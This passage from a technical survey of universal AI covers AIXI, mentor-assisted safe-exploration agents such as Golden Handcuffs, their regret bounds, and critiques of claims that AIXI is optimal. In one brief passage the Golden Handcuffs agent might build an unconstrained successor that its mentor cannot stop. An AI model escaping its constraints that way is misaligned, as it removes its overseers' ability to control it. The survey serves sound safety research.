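The first part is the dangerous one because an action whose effects differ slightly from those of the mentor's action has a small chance of sending the agent somewhere it can never leave, where it could lose up to one unit of reward on each of the $T$ steps. But the earlier guarantee makes the sum of these chances tend to zero as $T$ grows, so the expected loss, which is at most $T$ times that sum, grows more slowly than $T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for $n = 1$ and a million steps the sum is about 0.03 and the regret is about 32,000, or 3% of the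 possible reward.

In general, the regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithms. With $n = 10$, this falls to a tenth of $T$ only after about $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

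The agent ignores rewards and learns only what the mentor would do, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it cannot find out that a safe but clumsy mentor could do better. The advantage of this approach is that the mentor can have any level of skill, the state space can be infinite, and the agent needs no list of hypotheses.

### Golden Handcuffs

The most recent of these agents again considers all computable environments. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) modifies AIXI by changing the rewards it considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal mixture also allows rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. The threat of hell made AIXI dogmatic, but here it is useful because the designers decide which behaviour the agent will come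 to regard as safe.

The agent normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, with two exceptions:

- If its estimate of the best attainable value falls to −1 or below, a mentor acts for that step.
- With probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, it picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

With a discount factor of 0.9, these random lessons take up about 19% of the agent's time around step one million and 3% around step one billion. The first exception applies, on average, on at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$ steps. With the same discount factor, $L = 100$, and a weight of 1/1,024 on the true environment, this bound is about 6,900 steps.

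Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for any small $\epsilon$, the agent comes within $\epsilon$ of its best mentor's value on all but about $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ of the first $T$ steps. As with Mentee, this theorem alone would not count a fall into a trap as a failure. A second theorem addresses safety. Let $E$ be any event that a program of $K(E)$ bits can recognise from the history up to the agent's latest action. If

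$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the optimising part of the agent never brings about $E$ before a mentor has done so.

The proof relies on a universal mixture giving non-negligible probability to every simple possibility. For any simple event $E$ that has not happened yet, the mixture includes environments that agree with the whole past but give a reward of $-L$ forever once $E$ happens. If these environments have a combined probability of $p$ after $E$, the agent's value after $E$ is at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $p = 0.01$ and $L = 199$, this bound is $-1$, which is low enough for a mentor to take over. The agent therefore never chooses an action that would complete $E$.

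Protecting against events that take ten more bits to describe requires an $L$ about a thousand times as large. A larger $L$ also means the agent needs more precedents before it can cause an event on its own initiative. The optimising part can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$. If $L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$ is 100, $E$ must have happened nine times before the optimising part can cause it.

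The agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If curing a disease would be a simple event that no mentor can cause, the agent won't cure it either. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without its constraints, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it. Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable.

### How much the mentor has to know

| Agent | Environment | Mentor | Guarantee | Steps on which the mentor acts or answers |
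|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Any computable environment, bounded horizon | Any; exploration is only as safe as the mentor | Value at least matches the mentor's in the limit | A share that tends to zero, with no known rate |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | One of $N$ finite MDPs | Never enters traps, sometimes acts optimally | Near-optimal reward for a patient agent | Order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ |
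| *Avoiding Catastrophe* | Inputs to which local generalization applies | Any policy from a simple class | Risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's or falls below it | Order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ |
| *Safe Learning* | MDPs with traps and infinitely many states, with local generalization | Any policy from a simple class | Average reward approaches the mentor's or exceeds it | Order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
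| Golden Handcuffs | Any computable environment with rewards from 0 to 1 | One or more; must be safe for the agent to be safe | Nearly matches the best mentor on most steps; no simple event before a mentor causes it | Order $T^{2/3}$ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. An obvious objection to all five results is that they are circular, because someone must already know how to act safely and the agent merely borrows that knowledge.

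The objection also applies to the entries that allow any mentor, because their guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. Suppose a mentor makes a fatal error once in 10,000 steps on average. Its chance of surviving a million steps is about $e^{-100}$, and an agent that does equally well is useless over that period. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is none, it may be better to avoid the application.

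The mentor must also cope with situations it would never have entered on its own. Kosoy's conditions apply to every state, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. Handing control back can also be a problem, because Mentee may resume control at any step. For example, a pilot may begin a steep approach that is safe only if the pilot also completes the landing.

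Still, a mentor only has to know one safe action in the present situation and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues think it's better to let the mentor veto actions if it can recognise the risky ones. They doubt that it always can, since a mentor may avoid some dangers only because the actions that lead to them are too complicated and unfamiliar for it ever to try. All five agents also need the mentor on a shrinking share of steps, so the mentor can be somebody whose time is expensive.

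The two-door example shows that an agent needs some outside knowledge, so the practical choice is which kind to give it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. Its agent acts only on inputs close to familiar ones, and its regret grows more slowly than time if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can keep regret growing that slowly. Abstaining also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which may not be true for a self-driving car on a motorway.

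## What is left of the claim that AIXI is optimal

Researchers still describe AIXI as optimal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) calls an agent universal if, given enough time, it can match or surpass every other policy in every computable environment, and says that AIXI achieves this in theory. No agent can achieve this. If AIXI opens door 1, it earns nothing in the environment where door 1 is the bad one, while a policy that opens door 2 earns 1 per step there forever. The theorems about AIXI use weaker notions of optimality. Some hold for every policy, some depend on the choice of universal computer, and some do not hold for AIXI.

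### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least the same value in all of them and a higher value in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest weighted average value over all environments in the class, and every weight is positive. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one would therefore have a higher average than AIXI, which contradicts the definition.

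In a small class, this criterion can rule out bad policies. Suppose arm A always gives ½, and arm B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. One policy always pulls B, while a second pulls B once and switches to A only if it gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, both policies have value 1 if B always gives 1. If B always gives 0, the second policy has value 0.45 and the first has value 0. The first policy is therefore not Pareto optimal in the class that contains only these two environments.

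We can now add an environment in which the first pull of B gives 0. If the next pull is also B, it leads to a reward of 1 forever, and if it is A, it leads to 0 forever. The stubborn policy has value 0.9 here and the sensible one has value 0, so the sensible policy no longer does at least as well as the stubborn one in every environment.

Leike and Hutter prove that the class of all computable environments contains such a defence for every policy against every rival:

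1. Suppose a policy $\pi$ is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment, and better in some environment $\rho$.
2. The two policies must act differently in $\rho$. There is therefore a history $h$, possible under both, after which $\pi$ takes some action $a$ and the rival takes another.
3. Let $\mu$ be the environment that first produces the percepts in $h$. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is $a$, and 0 forever otherwise.
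4. Both policies earn the same in $\mu$ until the end of $h$. After that, $\pi$ earns 1 at every step and the rival earns 0. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$, which contradicts step 1.

If the policies first differ at the fourth step, the value of $\pi$ in $\mu$ is higher by $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The environment $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. The environment also needs only finitely many hidden states, so Pareto optimality is trivial in many smaller classes too.

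An agent that does nothing forever is therefore Pareto optimal in the same sense as AIXI. The criterion is easy to meet because one policy can't dominate another that does better in even a single environment, however implausible. One way to avoid this is to weight the environments and compare policies by their average performance.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, the score of a policy is its value before the first step, averaged over all computable environments with the weights of a universal mixture $\xi$:

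$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi.$$

AIXI has the highest score because it is defined as the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. Hutter calls this property balanced Pareto optimality. An agent that minimises expected reward under $\xi$ has the lowest score. Minimising is as hard as maximising, because replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns one task into the other. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives 1 and another that always gives 0.

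The weights depend on the choice of universal computer, but this hardly matters for prediction. Suppose computer $U'$ can run any program written for computer $U$ if it gets ten extra bits. Then every environment has at least about 1/1,024 of the weight under $U'$ that it has under $U$. The bound on a predictor's total loss is the logarithm of a weight, so changing computers adds at most ten bits to it. The Legg–Hutter score, however, is proportional to the weights themselves, so a policy that scores 0.9 under $U$ is guaranteed only about 0.0009 under $U'$.

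Leike and Hutter show that the score can change this much. The mixture from the section on the two doors puts nearly all its weight on a first choice between heaven and hell. Under this mixture, no deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999. An agent that takes the right first action and then does nothing outscores one that takes the wrong first action and then handles every situation perfectly.

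One can rig such a test against AIXI. Consider an environment where the first action AIXI chooses under its own mixture leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 in the mixture that defines the score, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

One can also keep the score fixed and change AIXI's mixture. The agent that minimises reward is incomputable, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight, and a finite table can list its actions in those steps. With two possible percepts, the table has about 18 trillion entries. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a chosen computable policy by giving high weight to environments where any deviation leads to the lowest possible reward forever. Such a prior can make AIXI copy the table and score within 0.01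 of the minimum.

The same kind of prior can give any computable policy a high score. Suppose the score is computed with a mixture that is dogmatic about doing nothing. The AIXI that uses this mixture has the maximal score and does nothing for its first 44 steps, so an agent that does nothing forever scores within 0.01 of the maximum.

### The notions side by side

Two further notions of optimality concern learning. A Bayesian agent is self-optimising in every class where some policy is, but no policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments, which is the class the table covers. Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal in that class, whatever universal prior it uses.

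| Notion | What it promises | Does AIXI have it? | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing regret per step | Almost no loss compared with the best informed policy | No | The two doors make it impossible for any agent |
| Bayes-optimality | The highest expected reward under the agent's prior | Yes | By definition |
| Pareto optimality | No rival is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Yes | Every policy has it |
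| Maximal Legg–Hutter score | The highest weighted average value over all environments | Yes | Only if the score uses the same mixture as the agent |
| Self-optimisation | A vanishing gap to the best attainable value, whoever produced the history | No | Bayesian agents have it in some narrower classes, such as communicating MDPs with a growing horizon |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | A gap that vanishes on average over time | No | BayesExp has it if its horizon grows more slowly than time |
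| Strong asymptotic optimality | A gap that vanishes | No | Inq has it if its horizon is bounded |
| On-policy convergence | Correct estimates, in the long run, of the value of the agent's own behaviour | Yes | The true environment must be in the class |

Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that AIXI had no remaining optimality result that was both nontrivial and independent of the choice of computer. They regarded weak asymptotic optimality as the only nontrivial kind an agent could achieve, but doubted that it was a good criterion. An agent can satisfy it by entering a trap, and BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. They left open what a good criterion would be. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) still describes objective guarantees as difficult to prove for universal agents, which cannot rely on simplifying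 assumptions such as the Markov property.

### What Bayes-optimality promises

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which most policies are not. Somebody who shares its prior and discounting has no reason to prefer any other agent. But Bayes-optimality is defined by an average over possible worlds, so it does not guarantee good performance in any particular one. The agent in the first section that never tries arm B is Bayes-optimal even in the world where avoiding that arm halves its reward at every step.

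Someone with a different prior may have good reason to prefer another agent. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a "relative theory", but say it may still serve as a gold standard. For a fixed computer, AIXI's score is a definite upper limit, and one can ask how close a computable agent comes to it under the same prior.

Even with a fixed prior, expected reward depends on how one interprets the programs in the universal mixture that may stop producing output. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the end of the interaction counts as death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If one instead rescales the probabilities so that the interaction always continues, always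 taking action 2 is worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the probability the mixture assigns to output stopping tends to match a real chance of death.

### The search for a natural universal computer

The dependence on the computer would matter less if one computer were the natural choice. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010, counting computers as natural if other computers can simulate them with short programs. One can picture this as a random walk between computers. A computer that receives random bits as its program may happen to behave like another computer, and the chance of this halves with every bit that the translation requires.

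Suppose there were only two computers, A and B, and A needed two bits to simulate B while B needed one bit to simulate A. The walk would go from A to B with probability 1/4 and from B to A with probability 1/2. It would spend two thirds of its time at A and one third at B, so A would be the more natural of the two, and these shares could serve as weights. With infinitely many computers, such stable shares need not exist, and Müller's attempt failed because they do not exist for the universal computers.

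Another proposal is the test described earlier, which limits how many extra bits a computer and an ordinary reference computer may need to simulate each other. Even a strict limit only weakens the dogmatic prior. With a limit of three bits, the agent would still follow a foolish policy as long as it expected that policy to yield more than an eighth of the maximum value. The choice of reference computer also remains arbitrary.

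*From AGI to ASI* says that the choice of prior may matter in practice, even though theorists often consider it irrelevant in the limit. It suggests that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a general predictor on them. Such data can correct a bad prior about anything they cover, but not about actions whose results nobody has observed, which are the actions that a dogmatic prior concerns.

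### How recent work states the claim

*From AGI to ASI* uses the Legg–Hutter score to place AI systems on a scale that runs from human-level intelligence through superintelligence to AIXI, which it describes as the theoretical upper bound. It calls AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. This is Bayes-optimality, so the claim is correct for a fixed computer.

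The paper also contrasts AIXI with standard reinforcement learning, which assumes stationary, ergodic or Markovian environments. AIXI's optimality covers a much broader class, but the paper doesn't mention that the guarantee is of a different kind. The reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2 is guaranteed to lose little reward in every communicating MDP of a given size, whereas AIXI is only guaranteed to do best on average over environments, and in some of them it loses half the reward forever.

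The upper bound also implies little about agents that behave like AIXI only after a while. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* argues that a variant called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence because its behaviour converges to AIXI's. This does not follow for the discounted score defined above. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earned nothing for 44 steps and then behaved exactly like AIXI could score at most 0.01, because rewards are discounted from the first step.

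Meulemans and colleagues call AIXI a theoretical gold standard for single-agent reinforcement learning and credit it with Pareto optimality and self-optimisation. But every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's environment class, so that property does not set AIXI apart. Bayesian agents are self-optimising in suitable environment classes, but AIXI is not self-optimising in its own class. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI may fail to converge to optimal behaviour, but they attribute this to a bad choice of prior, with the dogmatic prior as their main example. This understates the problem, since Orseau's theorem applies to every universal prior.

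They also point out a limit to on-policy convergence. AIXI is incomputable, so an environment that contains another AIXI agent lies outside its class, and its predictions there are not guaranteed to become correct. Earlier researchers solved this problem for agents like AIXI by letting the programs that describe environments consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also consults the oracle. This widens the class to include environments that contain other agents of the same kind. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, and a related construction of their own, for agents that also treat themselves as part of the world they predict. They prove that, if such an agent's hypotheses include the truth, its behaviour converges to an approximately best response to its beliefs about the world, including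 itself. Like Bayes-optimality, this standard is relative to the agent's beliefs.

Kim and Lee make a stronger claim, that their agent AIQI achieves a relaxed form of strong asymptotic optimality. For each action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it occasionally explores at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI can come within 0.1 of the best attainable value by predicting rewards over 66 steps, rounding them to thousandths and keeping to the exploration rate of 0.1% mentioned earlier. The theorem assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true distribution of its future rewards.

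The proof starts from the fact that the gap at one step is at most 0.9 times the expected gap at the next, plus the loss from the agent's present choice alone. Applying this bound 39 times reduces the contribution of the final gap to $0.9^{39} \approx 0.016$, within the 0.02 the proof allows for it. The proof also allows a combined 0.06 for rounding, the limited horizon and exploration, and 0.02 for remaining prediction errors, for a total of 0.1.

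Kim and Lee also prove that an agent with this property is eventually nearly Bayes-optimal, because its shortfall in the mixture is at most a weighted average of its shortfalls in the candidate environments. The converse is false, because AIXI is Bayes-optimal from the first step but may never find out which arm is better.

AIQI is not self-optimising, however. If another policy produced the history, AIQI can learn the wrong values from it. Suppose that in each round an agent goes left or right, for no reward, and then presses a green or a red button. After going left, either button gives ½. After going right, green gives 1 and red gives 0. The earlier policy tried everything often but pressed red 90% of the time. A Bayesian planner that takes over can work out that going right and pressing green earns 1. AIQI predicts an average reward of 0.1 after going right, because that is what the earlier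 policy earned there, so it goes left. It can correct this only from its own experience.

Kim and Lee prove that such failures exist even if AIQI is allowed a small permanent gap. AIXI would succeed in the same classes, because they admit a self-optimising policy and Hutter's theorem applies. AIQI approaches the best attainable value in environments where AIXI stops exploring too early, but AIXI makes better use of a history that another agent produced.
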